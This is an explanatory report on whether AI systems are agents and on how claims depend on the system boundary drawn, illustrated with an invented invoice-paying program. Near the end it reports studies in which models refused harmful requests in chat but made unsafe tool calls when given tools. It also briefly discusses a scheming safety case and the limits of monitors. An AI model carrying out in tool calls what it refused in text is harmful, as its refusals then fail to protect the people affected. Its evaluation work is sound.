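# Claims that an AI system is not an agent, and where they draw the system's boundary

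## What exactly is being called an agent or a tool?

In the usual technical sense, an AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking several actions in a row with little human involvement between them. A tool answers or assists but leaves the user to act. People use both words for products built on large language models, and sometimes for the same product. Whether "this AI is not an agent" is true often depends on what the speaker counts as the AI: the trained model alone, the model with the software that runs it, or all of that together with the people who supervise it. The *system boundary* is the line between what counts as part of the system and what counts as its surroundings.

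### From a text predictor to a program that acts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, writes the model as a function p_θ from finite sequences of tokens to probability distributions over the vocabulary, the fixed list of all tokens. The θ stands for the weights, the numbers set during training. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives the example input "The first person to walk on the Moon was". The function assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the most likely continuation is "Neil Armstrong". The computation ends once the function has produced the distribution, and with its weights fixed, the function keeps nothing from one input to the next.

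To produce a whole sentence, a sampling routine draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the function again on the longer text, repeating until it draws a token that marks the end. Most people count this routine as part of the model, though strictly it is outside the function.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes two things that must be added to a language model to make a chat interface. One is software that interleaves the user's text with the model's. The other is an opening passage, written like a play script, that sets up a dialogue. In Shanahan's version, this passage introduces a human and a clever, knowledgeable AI. The user never sees it, and the model merely continues the script. Developers also train models further on sample requests and preferred answers, which makes them better at following instructions.

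Software can also call the model again without waiting for a person. It stores the output, such as a plan or a list of finished steps, and includes it in the next input. At step two, the only information the model has about step one is the text that the software supplies again. This software is called a *scaffold*. Liu uses the other common name, harness, and reports the popular definition "agent = model + harness". By this usage, an ordinary chat interface is also a harness, so the definition covers more than most people would expect.

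Confusingly, "tool" also has a narrower sense, which is something the AI uses, such as a database search, a file edit, or an email. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for developers who build on its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer's application sends the model a request along with a list of available operations and the input format for each. The model's reply may contain a structured request that names an operation and fills in the inputs. The application runs the operation and sends the whole exchange back with the result added. This repeats until the model replies without a tool request.

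Permissions are also part of the application. The developer decides which operations exist, which accounts they can access and what limits apply. The model receives a description of each operation and its results, but not the code. A per-payment cap written into that code therefore applies whatever text the model produces, though it doesn't limit the total of several smaller payments.

The line is less clear in commercial practice than in this description. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and a single request can trigger several searches before the developer's application receives a reply. A customer who buys access to "a model" may therefore be getting a model that already runs in a loop with tools.

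The remaining additions are the people who approve the system's actions and the organisation that employs them. A developer can make the application wait for someone's approval before it runs certain operations. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, describe a range from confirmation of every action to confirmation of none. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats the position on this range as a design decision. It separates autonomy, which is affected by whether the system seeks approval, from agency, which is affected by its power to change an environment through tools. The organisation grants the permissions and holds the bank account, but it may have built none of the software. Nannini and colleagues point out that the model's provider, the system's provider and the deployer can be separate legal entities.

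### An invoice program at four boundaries

Nannini and colleagues include an agent for finance departments in their catalogue of common business agents. It connects to banking and accounting software, extracts data from PDF invoices, checks the invoices against purchase orders, routes them for approval and triggers payment.

Suppose a furniture maker runs such a program. One night a timber supplier emails an invoice for 38 panels at €110 each, a total of €4,180. The model's first output is a request to look up the purchase order. The scaffold runs the search, and the order matches the invoice. The model's second output is a request for the delivery record, which shows only 36 panels. The program emails the supplier about the missing two, receives a corrected invoice for €3,960 and pays it. The company has set the payment tool to release payments of up to €5,000 immediately, and a clerk has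 to approve anything larger.

| Boundary | What is inside | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network with its fixed weights | Turn the text of an invoice into more text, including a well-formed payment request | Open the mailbox, look up an order, move money |
| Deployed system | The model with its scaffold, tools, permissions and interface, as actually run | Compare records, write to suppliers, send payments up to €5,000 | Release a larger payment |
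| Human-AI system | The deployed system and the clerk | Send larger payments, or refuse them | Change the company's rules on who may approve what |
| Organisation | The company, with its staff, accounts and contracts | Set or lift the limit, switch the program off, owe the debt and dispute it | Alter the model's weights, if it rents the model from someone else |

The payment request is the same text in the first and second rows. Without the scaffold, it stays on a screen. A person could copy the details into the bank's website and the money would still move, but that person would have made the payment. Riedl and Desai (2025) base their account of language models on this point in *AI Agents and the Law*. They argue that such models cannot natively act on the world, and that the models' harms are "blunted" because a human user has to interpret the output and act on it. In the third row, the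 human-AI system includes a clerk, but the clerk had no part in paying the €3,960.

The distinction between a model and a system is now standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than a hundred experts, classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. In everyday speech, people often drop the distinction. Shanahan complained in 2022 that people were using "large language model" for both models and systems.

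### Working criteria for an agent

Under most current definitions, an agent pursues a goal over several steps, acts on its surroundings, adjusts to the results and needs little human involvement. Nannini and colleagues list planning, calling outside tools, taking intermediate steps without approval for each one, changing outside systems and adapting to feedback. The OECD, whose definitions many lawmakers borrow, gives nearly the same list in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*. It also stresses that agentic systems operate among other agents, people and institutional processes, which is a reason to take the two wider boundaries seriously. A speaker at an Anthropic developer conference gave the shortest definition, "Agents are models using tools in a loop" (Willison, 2025).

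The furniture maker's deployed system meets all of the core criteria. It had an invoice to settle, wrote to a supplier and paid, and changed its plan when the delivery record showed a shortfall, all without anyone intervening. The model alone does poorly on the same criteria. It can produce a plan as text, but the text by itself changes nothing outside the model, and the model receives the delivery record only through the scaffold.

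*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds for choosing which products to document. It required at least three autonomous tool calls, the ability to work from a high-level task without step-by-step instructions, write access to a computer and a choice of tools. It also required generality, meaning that a system can adapt to new tasks. A program that only handles invoices would probably fail the generality requirement, although Nannini and colleagues list such a program as an agent. Whether a system counts as an agent therefore depends on the test used as well as on where the system's boundary is drawn.

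Whether a program counts as an agent can also depend on how its next step is chosen. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* separates workflows, in which the developer's code fixes the order of steps, from agents, in which the model's output determines which tool runs next. The invoice program could be built either way. In the workflow version, the code always extracts, matches, checks the delivery and pays, and it calls the model only to read the PDF. Both versions send money to suppliers, but only the version in which the model's output determines the next step is an agent in Anthropic's sense, although Anthropic calls both "agentic systems".

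Other papers define agents differently. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) notes that traditional AI research called anything that perceives its environment and acts on it an agent, a definition that includes thermostats. The paper instead treats agency as a matter of degree. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) uses a minimal definition, under which any component that takes a prompt and returns a response is an agent, even without tools, so a plain chatbot qualifies.

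The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an official answer to a frequent question about the EU's AI law, acknowledges that the term is "often used inconsistently" and has no legal definition. It does find broad agreement that an agent, at a minimum, takes in input from its environment and executes actions that may affect that environment. Its example of such an action is "issuing function calls", which are structured requests that the model outputs. If issuing the request is the action, a model with a list of tools in its input already acts. Anthropic's documentation implies instead that the action is running the requested operation, in which case nothing acts until the scaffold runs it.

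An agent differs from a tool in that it takes the last step itself. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls language models "copilots", which produce content on request, and agents "autopilots", which take actions towards a goal on a user's behalf. Staufer and colleagues make the same distinction by how harm occurs. Chatbots often cause harm when people act on what they read, whereas an agent can cause it directly. A *tool claim* is the claim that an AI only answers or assists, and does not pursue goals by acting. It would be correct for an invoice program that read the PDF, displayed "two panels missing" and stopped.

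### The agent in law

The word "agent" has an older meaning in law. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American common law quoted by Kolt and by Riedl and Desai, defines agency as a relationship between two persons. The principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) starts from an Australian definition based on authority to create legal relations between a principal and third parties.

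A buyer whom the furniture maker authorises to order timber is its agent in this sense and owes it duties. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent sent to buy goods for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000. The duty of loyalty forbids the agent from billing the full $10,000 and keeping the difference. An agent who is authorised to spend $100 but spends $150 may have to cover the other $50. None of this applies to the invoice program, which does not consent to anything and has no money to cover an overpayment.

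Something can be an agent in the legal sense without being one in the technical sense, and vice versa. Blycha and colleagues note that a company can be a legal agent because the law treats it as a person. A purchasing firm that used no AI and did everything by post would be one. No AI system has legal personhood so far, but a system can meet the technical definition without it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes the agents of computer science as tools that augment people's capacity, while a legal agent extends the principal's legal personality. A lawyer can therefore call the invoice program a tool and an engineer can call it an agent without disagreeing.

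### How two correct descriptions collide

Even after setting the legal sense aside, people can disagree about whether an AI is an agent. Suppose two employees of the furniture maker are talking on the morning after the timber payment. One says the AI is not an agent because it is a function that turns text into probabilities and cannot make payments. The other says it clearly is an agent because it found two panels missing overnight, wrote to the supplier and paid €3,960 while the office was empty. Both have their facts right, but the first employee uses "the AI" to mean the model, and the second uses it to mean the deployed system.

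An *agency verdict*, then, is an answer under a stated test and a stated boundary, and it is incomplete if either is missing. Formal tests of agency are themselves disputed, but the two employees could use the same working criteria and still disagree because they draw the boundary differently. Philosophers' verdicts also depend on the boundary. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) deny that a language model is an autonomous agent, partly because it does not generate its own norms or goals, but they hold that a model and a human coupled together can produce new forms of agency. Shanahan similarly argues that ascribing beliefs to the bare model is a category mistake, whereas it at least makes sense to ask whether a whole dialogue system has beliefs, even if the answer for a simple one is still no.

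The first employee's statement is harmless as a description of the model. It is no longer harmless if the company uses "the AI cannot move money" as a reason to lift the €5,000 limit, which was there because the deployed system can move money.

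## Why can the same software pass and fail a test of agency?

Even if the furniture maker's two employees agreed on a boundary, they could still disagree about whether the invoice program is an agent. Definitions of agency contain words such as "goal" and "adapts", and someone has to decide what counts as a goal or as adapting before applying the definition. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) call the full set of these decisions, including the boundary, a reference frame. They argue that any measurement of a system's agency depends on the reference frame, and they expect this to hold however the definition is worded.

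### Four conditions and the choices behind them

Abel and colleagues build on a definition from *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009). As they present it, a system is an agent only if it has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in light of that goal.

They illustrate the boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person using a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on what the person is doing. They illustrate the source of action by contrasting a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. The wall "falls", but the ball and its operator started the fall. Tracing an action to its source requires a causal model, and someone has to choose what the model includes.

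Goals are harder to identify, because some goal can be made to fit any behaviour. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C fits the description "wants 20°C", and a rock on a slope fits "wants to roll downhill". A technical version of this problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer from a system's behaviour what reward it is pursuing. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because no action is then worse than another. Ruling out such empty answers takes an additional principle, such as preferring simple explanations or asking, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett does, whether it is useful to describe the system as having goals.

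Adaptivity matters most for language models. A fixed rule that assigns an output to every input is adaptive if any change in output counts, since its output changes with the input, but not if the rule itself must change.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as "purely philosophical" and leave a mathematical definition of reference frames and a formal proof to later work. Their supporting claims are also weaker than their main claim. They write that nearly all agents admit several plausible boundaries, and that in some cases the choice of causal variables decides whether a model contains an agent. This shows that verdicts can change with the frame, not that they always do. A healthy adult would probably count as an agent under any sensible set of choices. They also call the choices arbitrary, but having to choose doesn't make every choice equally good, and they list how to choose defensibly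 as an open problem.

### A causal test

On the source of action, Abel and colleagues rely on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which proposes a test that an experimenter could in principle run. Under this test, an agent is a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for what to do in each situation, if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, since it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

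The test uses variables, which can take different values, and mechanisms, the rules that determine how each variable depends on the others. In the paper's main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and goes left or right. The direction it sets off in is a variable. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the opposite side a quarter of the time, and how slippery the floor is counts as a mechanism. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30.

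Now the experimenter changes a mechanism, so that the cheese is on the right with probability 0.1. The two figures swap. A mouse that has had enough trials to notice starts going left, so its decision rule has responded to a change in the effects of its decisions. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that looks for this pattern by changing mechanisms one at a time and recording which others respond. The response counts as a sign of a decision only if it also disappears when the experimenter cuts the decision off from its effects.

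A thermostat alone fails the test, but a thermostat taken together with its design process passes. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for most programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

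Kenton and colleagues also state that the result depends on which variables the model includes. If one modeller includes the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, the algorithm labels the blueprint as the decision and accuracy as the goal. If another modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer itself becomes the decision. If a third leaves out accuracy instead, the blueprint is the decision and the goal is a certain kind of thermometer. They consider all three models reasonable. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) identifies a further weakness in *Discovering Agents*. The same causal model can be written with or without separate variables for its mechanisms, and the algorithm finds an agent in only one version.

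Some choices about how to model a system are mistakes, though. An actor-critic system has one component that picks actions and another that predicts how much reward they will bring. The test finds two agents in a detailed model of this system and one in a coarser model. Kenton and colleagues accept both models, but they reject a diagram that treats only the critic as an agent, because it leads to the false conclusion that the system is not trying to influence the world around it.

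### The invoice program when payments fail

Suppose the model behind the invoice program has the corrected timber invoice, the order and the delivery record in its input. It gives a probability of 0.95 to a payment request and 0.05 to an email to the supplier. The supplier's bank account then closes, so every payment to it bounces. Given the same input, the model still gives the same probabilities, because its weights are fixed and the text contains nothing about the account. The model fails the causal test because its output would be the same whatever payments did.

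In the deployed system, the scaffold runs the request, the bank rejects it, and the scaffold adds "payment rejected: account closed" to the next input. With this longer input, the model might give a probability of 0.02 to another payment request and 0.98 to an email asking for new account details. Only the function's input has changed. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and regains his ability to act by leaving himself notes and photographs.

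Whether the deployed system passes depends on what counts as its policy. If the policy is the complete rule from everything in the input to the next action, it always included "after a rejection, write to the supplier", so nothing has adapted. If the policy is what the program does first with a new invoice, the result depends on whether the scaffold keeps its notes. If the scaffold deletes them after each invoice, the program will send the next payment to the closed account too. If it keeps a note about the account, the program can start with an email next time, like a mouse that has learned where the cheese is now.

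The system's boundary can also be drawn to include training. If the model's provider trained it on records of bounced payments, the weights would change, and the 0.95 for the original input might fall to 0.10. The model together with its training process therefore passes the test, while the model alone fails both before and after retraining. Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider how a system was made may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

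### Quantities that change with the boundary

Reinforcement learning defines many of the relevant quantities exactly, so researchers can calculate the effect of moving a boundary. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) discusses a program that learns to play a video game from the screen. Programmers commonly shrink the image before it reaches the neural network. The shrinking can count as part of the environment or the agent, and the program runs identically either way.

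Even so, the optimal policy can differ, and so can the value of a situation, which is the total reward expected from it. An agent that receives the full image has more information than one that receives the small image. In the extreme case, the agent's input includes the state of the game's random number generator, and the optimal policy is that of a player who knows every dice roll in advance.

Jiang also gives an example with two equally likely situations, A and B. The only possible action earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner cannot tell A from B and predicts 0.5 every time. If the agent receives A or B and its own processing loses the difference, the prediction is off by 0.5 every time, an average squared error of 0.25. A standard theorem guarantees a reward of at least 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is useless because rewards are never negative. If the difference is lost before anything reaches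 the agent, there is only one situation and the prediction is exactly right on average. The same theorem then guarantees 0.5, which is what the learner earns on average under either description.

According to Jiang, the quantities that depend on the boundary include the optimal policy, the value functions and the Bellman error, a common measure of how inconsistent a learner's predictions are from one step to the next. The average reward that a fixed policy collects from the usual starting conditions does not. Anyone can estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the total rewards.

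The invoice program extracts text from the PDF, a step like the shrinking of the image. Suppose a supplier sends a copy of an old invoice stamped "already paid", and the extraction misses the stamp. If the extraction is part of the surroundings, paying may have been the best choice given the text the model received. If it is part of the system, the system received the stamped page and misread it. The company pays twice either way, but whether the system made a mistake depends on where the boundary is drawn.

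### Verdicts by test and boundary

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) proposes another test, based on how a system transforms information. Class I systems have no memory and pass their input on, perhaps scaled up or down. Class II systems transform it by a fixed rule and may have memory. In Class III systems, earlier outputs change the rule itself. In symbols, the output is R_t = T_t[I_t], where I_t is the input and T_t is the current rule, and the next rule is T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t). The output may also include random noise. Under this test, only a Class III system can be an agent, though not every Class III system is one.

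The table applies this test, the working criteria from the previous section, the causal test and the 2009 conditions to the invoice program. Except for Barandiaran and Almendros's verdict on language models, the entries are this report's applications of the tests, not findings from the papers.

| Boundary | Working criteria | Causal test (Kenton and colleagues) | 2009 conditions (Barandiaran and colleagues) | Class III (Kagan and colleagues) |
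|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with fixed weights | No, it only produces text | No, the same input gives the same probabilities | No, it neither produces itself nor sets its own goals | No, the rule is fixed |
| Deployed system | Yes | Yes, if notes about failed payments change how it starts on later invoices; no, if the notes count as input to a fixed policy | Probably not, since the company builds it, runs it and sets its goals | Depends on whether the notes are part of the rule |
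| Human-AI system | Yes | Yes, the clerk would stop approving payments that bounce | Disputed | Yes, because of the clerk |
| Model with its training process | Doubtful, since it works towards a target but changes only the weights | Yes, retraining gives a different policy | Probably not, since developers set the target | Yes, outputs lead to changes in the weights |

The model alone fails all four tests, which is good support for the employee's claim that it is not an agent. The deployed system passes some of the tests and fails others.

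Adding the clerk makes some of the tests easy to pass, for reasons that have little to do with the software. Kagan and colleagues classify a system by its highest-class process and hold that biological nervous systems reach Class III, so any system that contains a clerk does too. When a human and a robot have the same goal, Kenton and colleagues' algorithm assigns all their decisions to one agent, which they count as an error. There is also a serious argument that the pair can be an agent in its own right. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk argues that the 2009 conditions belong to the only approach that can demonstrate autonomous agency in human-machine systems and groups, and that definitions based on intention cannot do so.

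### Does this make agency a matter of perspective?

Kagan and colleagues object in a footnote that if agency depends on the observer's frame of reference, it is a property of perspective and "could no longer serve as an objective feature of a system". This is a serious worry for anyone who wants to base a rule on agency, because a company and its critics could each pick the frame that suits them.

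One reply is that a relative fact is still a fact. A passenger walking along a moving train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and both can be measured. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) makes a similar reply. It defines agents relative to a chosen level of description and time span, but it denies that the result is "an arbitrary observer effect" and compares systems only under matching choices.

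An auditor can check this reply with the invoice program. The auditor connects the deployed system, with its memory switched on, to a dummy bank and decides in advance to record only the first action on each new invoice. While the bank is working, the program starts with a payment on 19 of 20 invoices. The bank then rejects everything for a few weeks, and the program starts with a payment on 2 of the next 20. The program passes, but it would have failed if the second count had also been 19, whatever the auditor hoped for. Another auditor who made the same choices would expect about the same counts.

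In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) studied simulated creatures that catch or avoid falling blocks. Each creature had a "brain" of at most eight on-off nodes, made up of one or two sensors, two motors and up to four hidden nodes. The researchers kept the boundary and the nodes fixed and calculated how much of the direct cause of each movement lay in the hidden nodes and how much in the sensors. They expected a larger internal contribution in creatures that had evolved under more demanding conditions. Creatures with only one sensor showed this, but those that had evolved on a harder task showed a smaller internal contribution than the baseline group. That unexpected result would have been unlikely if the measure had only reflected the researchers' perspective.

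The reply works only if people fix more than the test and the boundary. The auditor also had to choose which action to record, whether memory was on, how long to wait and how large a drop would count. Two careful auditors could disagree about a result of 15 payments out of 20 in the second round. The comparison with speed also overstates the similarity, because physics has a formula for converting a speed from one frame to another, and no such formula exists for agency. The closest equivalent is Jiang's average reward, which is the same at every boundary, but it measures what a system achieves, not whether it is an agent.

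Kagan and colleagues' own test has the same problem. Their example of a Class II system is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. It becomes Class III when they add a slow adjustment of its input. But this adjustment also follows fixed equations. If the adjusted settings count as part of the device's memory, the whole device follows a fixed rule again. Someone therefore has to decide what is memory and what is rule, and Abel and colleagues found that adaptivity depends on the same choice.

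A more radical answer is that the system must draw its own boundary. *Defining Agency* requires a system to define its own individuality. Abel and colleagues drop this requirement and let an observer draw the boundary. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if an agent needs an observer to separate it from its surroundings, the observer needs another observer, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because its own activity produces and maintains its membrane. *A Matter of Time* (2026) similarly bases agency on a system's existing organisation. It treats Markov blankets, sets of variables that statistically separate a system's inside from its outside, as redescriptions of that organisation.

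This makes the verdict more objective but much less useful to the furniture maker. The 2009 definition is not restricted to living things, so software that maintained itself might qualify one day. The invoice program does not maintain itself, so it would probably fail whether its payment limit was €5,000 or €5 million.

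## When does the choice of boundary become a way to avoid a conclusion?

The choice of boundary becomes a way to avoid a conclusion, even unintentionally, when someone uses evidence about part of a system to state a conclusion about the whole without explaining why it follows. For example, the model in a product may not be an agent, but that alone doesn't show that the product isn't one.

### A change of subject

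Suppose the furniture maker's insurer asks whether the invoice program could send money that nobody approved. The software's seller answers in three steps:

1. The model is not an agent.
2. Things that are not agents do not send money without approval.
3. Therefore the product does not send money without approval.

This example is invented. Step 1 is about the model and step 3 is about the product. The first two steps imply only that the model doesn't send money without approval, which is true but doesn't answer the insurer's question. To reach step 3, the seller must also assume that if the model is not an agent, the product containing it isn't one either. This is a *transfer premise*, the assumption that what holds for a part also holds for the whole.

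Step 2 is also false. A standing order at a bank pays the rent every month without anyone approving each payment, yet few people would call it an agent. So even proving that the whole product is not an agent would not answer the insurer.

Argumentation theorists call the faulty step from parts to whole the fallacy of composition. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst argue in *The fallacies of composition and division* that a property carries over only if it meets two conditions. It must be absolute, meaning that you can establish it without comparing the thing to a standard for its kind, and it must not depend on how the parts fit together. So a chair with only wooden parts is wooden, but one with only cheap parts can be expensive. Sodium and chlorine are both poisonous, but together they make table salt.

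Agency depends on how the parts fit together. The invoice program's model, scaffold and payment tool each fail the working criteria for an agent on their own, but the connected program meets them. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that the program isn't an agent because none of its parts is. It is equally faulty to argue that the model must have goals of its own because the program settled an invoice overnight, which is the fallacy of division.

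*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves formally that components that are safe separately can be unsafe together. In its framework, a new capability can require several others at once. For example, suppose that paying without approval requires both writing a valid payment request and running it. A component that can do only one of these can't pay without approval, but two components that can each do one of them can do so together. Spera acknowledges that the counterexample in the proof is deliberately minimal and that similar results are long established in logic and computer security. The proof doesn't show that most combinations are dangerous. However, steps that need several capabilities at once are common. Spera found them in 42.6% of recorded multi-tool runs from two public benchmarks, although such steps aren't necessarily harmful.

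Testing parts in pairs isn't always enough either. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) reports sets of three scaffold updates that were safe individually and in pairs but caused a safety violation when all three were combined. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a related result for groups of agents. It notes that a monitor that reads every agent's input could catch some of these combinations, but would be hard to use in practice because the agents may belong to different parties.

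### Evidence that would repair the argument

One way to test a transfer premise is to give a model the same requests with and without tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) did this with five open models in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote 2,304 prompts in matched groups of three: a request in plain chat, the same request with tools available, and a version with tools and added pressure. They took the harmful requests each model had refused in chat and measured what share led to an unsafe tool call once tools were available. If refusals carried over perfectly, that share would be close to zero. Without added pressure, it ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B.

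Even the 10% is less reassuring than it looks, because Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. However, the versions with tools also named the tools to use, so the wording may explain some of the gap. The models were also fairly small, with at most 70 billion parameters, so the exact rates may not apply to the strongest current models. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) had already reported cases in all six models it tested where the model refused a request in text but carried it out with a tool call.

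Engineers can sometimes infer that a whole system is safe by checking its parts separately. *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation* (2025) proves that separately verified program modules can be combined safely if they conform to stated interfaces, which record what each module assumes and guarantees. The furniture maker's €5,000 limit could serve as a simple interface. If the payment tool is also the program's only route to the bank, the deployed system cannot send a larger payment without the clerk. An auditor can confirm the limit and the single route from the code and the account permissions, without testing the model. This would establish a limit on each payment but not on the total paid.

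### Four ways to shift the boundary

The grouping into four moves is this report's own, and the quotations that illustrate them are invented.

A seller can narrow the boundary to the model by saying, "Our AI only predicts text, so it can't pay an invoice twice." *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar mistake in research on fair algorithms. It calls the mistake the framing trap, which is the failure to model the whole system in which a social standard such as fairness has to hold. The paper's example is software that scores how likely defendants are to miss their court dates. The software's developers might guarantee that decisions based on the scores will not treat racial groups too differently, but judges make the decisions and don't always follow the scores. Suppose the software recommends detaining 30 of every 100 defendants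 in each of two groups. If a judge follows it for one group but detains 10 more people in the other, the court's decisions are unequal even though the software's recommendations are equal.

The boundary can also be drawn too widely, to include a person who supposedly decides, as in "Your finance team decides every payment." The furniture maker's clerk sees only payments above €5,000, so no person decided to pay the €3,960 for timber. Selbst and colleagues recommend including people in the system because their real behaviour changes the outcome. Adding the clerk without asking which payments the clerk sees ignores that behaviour and credits the system with a safeguard that was absent.

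A company can also narrow the boundary in time by saying, "We were only testing it when it paid the wrong supplier." "Testing" describes what the company was trying to do, but if the test used the real bank account, the supplier still received real money.

The last move exaggerates the software's independence to shed responsibility, as in "The AI chose to pay them by itself, so the loss isn't ours." The speaker calls the software an agent but leaves out the people who gave it access to the account and set its limit. California's AB 316 bars this defence. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm" (GovBuddy, *AB 316*). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no case in which such a defence had succeeded, though Air Canada had tried a version of it over its chatbot. Business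 groups worried that courts might exclude all evidence about how an AI behaved, but the final text explicitly allows evidence on causation, on whether the harm was foreseeable and on other people's fault. The furniture maker could therefore still show that its supplier had sent a forged invoice.

### Good reasons to narrow

The work often requires a narrow boundary. An engineer who wants to know why the program paid for 38 panels instead of 36 has to test the parts separately. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI components that predict how their surroundings will change, notes that evidence about such a component can locate a defect but doesn't establish how the defect will affect decisions.

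Companies also divide the work. The model's provider can't test the furniture maker's payment limit, which it has never seen, and the furniture maker can't retrain a model it rents. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats the boundary as relative, so the system under assessment can be a model or an agent with its scaffold and guardrails. Selbst and colleagues concede that including everyone and everything that interacts with the software would remove the benefits of abstraction. They suggest including at least one technical and one social element, and consider it crucial to state which parts a fairness guarantee covers.

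An honest narrow claim about the invoice program could be short: "The model read the correct total on 988 of 1,000 test invoices. We did not test payments." The insurer can use that result and knows to ask about payments next.

### Three checks

The three checks below are also this report's own. They apply to claims and don't require anyone to guess at motives.

A reader can start by replacing "the AI" with a full description of the deployed system. "The AI cannot move money" becomes "The model, connected to our bank account through a tool that releases up to €5,000 without approval, cannot move money", which is false. "The AI cannot send a payment above €5,000 without the clerk" stays true after the same substitution, if the payment tool is the only route to the bank.

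Sometimes nobody outside the company can fully describe the system. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use) about whether its AI could scheme, meaning pursue hidden goals against its developers' wishes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the published paper did not make clear whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its scaffold, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. Readers therefore can't tell which system the conclusion covers, though this is not evidence that DeepMind was avoiding anything.

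Comparing what the same party tells different audiences also helps. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Gieryn (1983) studied how scientists describe science when setting it apart from something else. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall stressed that science was useful and based on observation when he contrasted it with religion, but stressed theory and knowledge for its own sake when he contrasted it with engineering. Both descriptions supported his case for more public money and authority for scientists.

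Gieryn's later example is closer to a dispute about AI. In 1982, US officials wanted tighter controls on scientific communication because they feared it was helping the Soviet military. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences replied that universities did basic research, which was separate from the technology the Soviets were exploiting. But when the panel argued for more funding, it stressed how much technology depended on that same research. Gieryn writes that such separations aim at "immunity from blame" for what others do with scientific knowledge. He also writes that nobody can accuse Tyndall or the panel of "bad faith", because science is both pure and applied.

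A seller who tells customers "it settles your invoices overnight" and tells the insurer "it only predicts text" could defend both statements, since each is true at some boundary. Contradictory descriptions are therefore a reason to look closer, not proof of dishonesty. The important question is whether each audience received the description its decision depends on. The insurer needed a description of the deployed system, because only that system makes the payments the insurer has to cover.

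Finally, a reader can check whether the evidence and the conclusion are about the same system. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffold and C is the context, including users and oversight. In its hypothetical example, two clinics use the same model, but one clinic's software passes questions about drugs straight to the model, while the other's first asks for the patient's history, medications and allergies. Testing M alone cannot distinguish the two deployments, because M is the same in both.

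A scaffold's effect can vary from model to model, so a tester can't simply add it to the model's score. Vishwarupe and colleagues compared three models in four scaffolds, using 180 transcripts. A scaffold meant to help users verify answers raised one model to the top score for supporting verification but had no measurable effect on another. A good result for one combination of model and scaffold is therefore weak evidence about another combination.

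Evidence from a complete system can also fail this check if it is the wrong system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner and argued to regulators that the subsystem's successful record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. But the subsystem differed in key ways in the MAX-8, and nobody had told the pilots. Fatal accidents followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year. The seller of the invoice program would make the same kind of argument if it offered the insurer a spotless record from another customer, whose clerk approved every payment.

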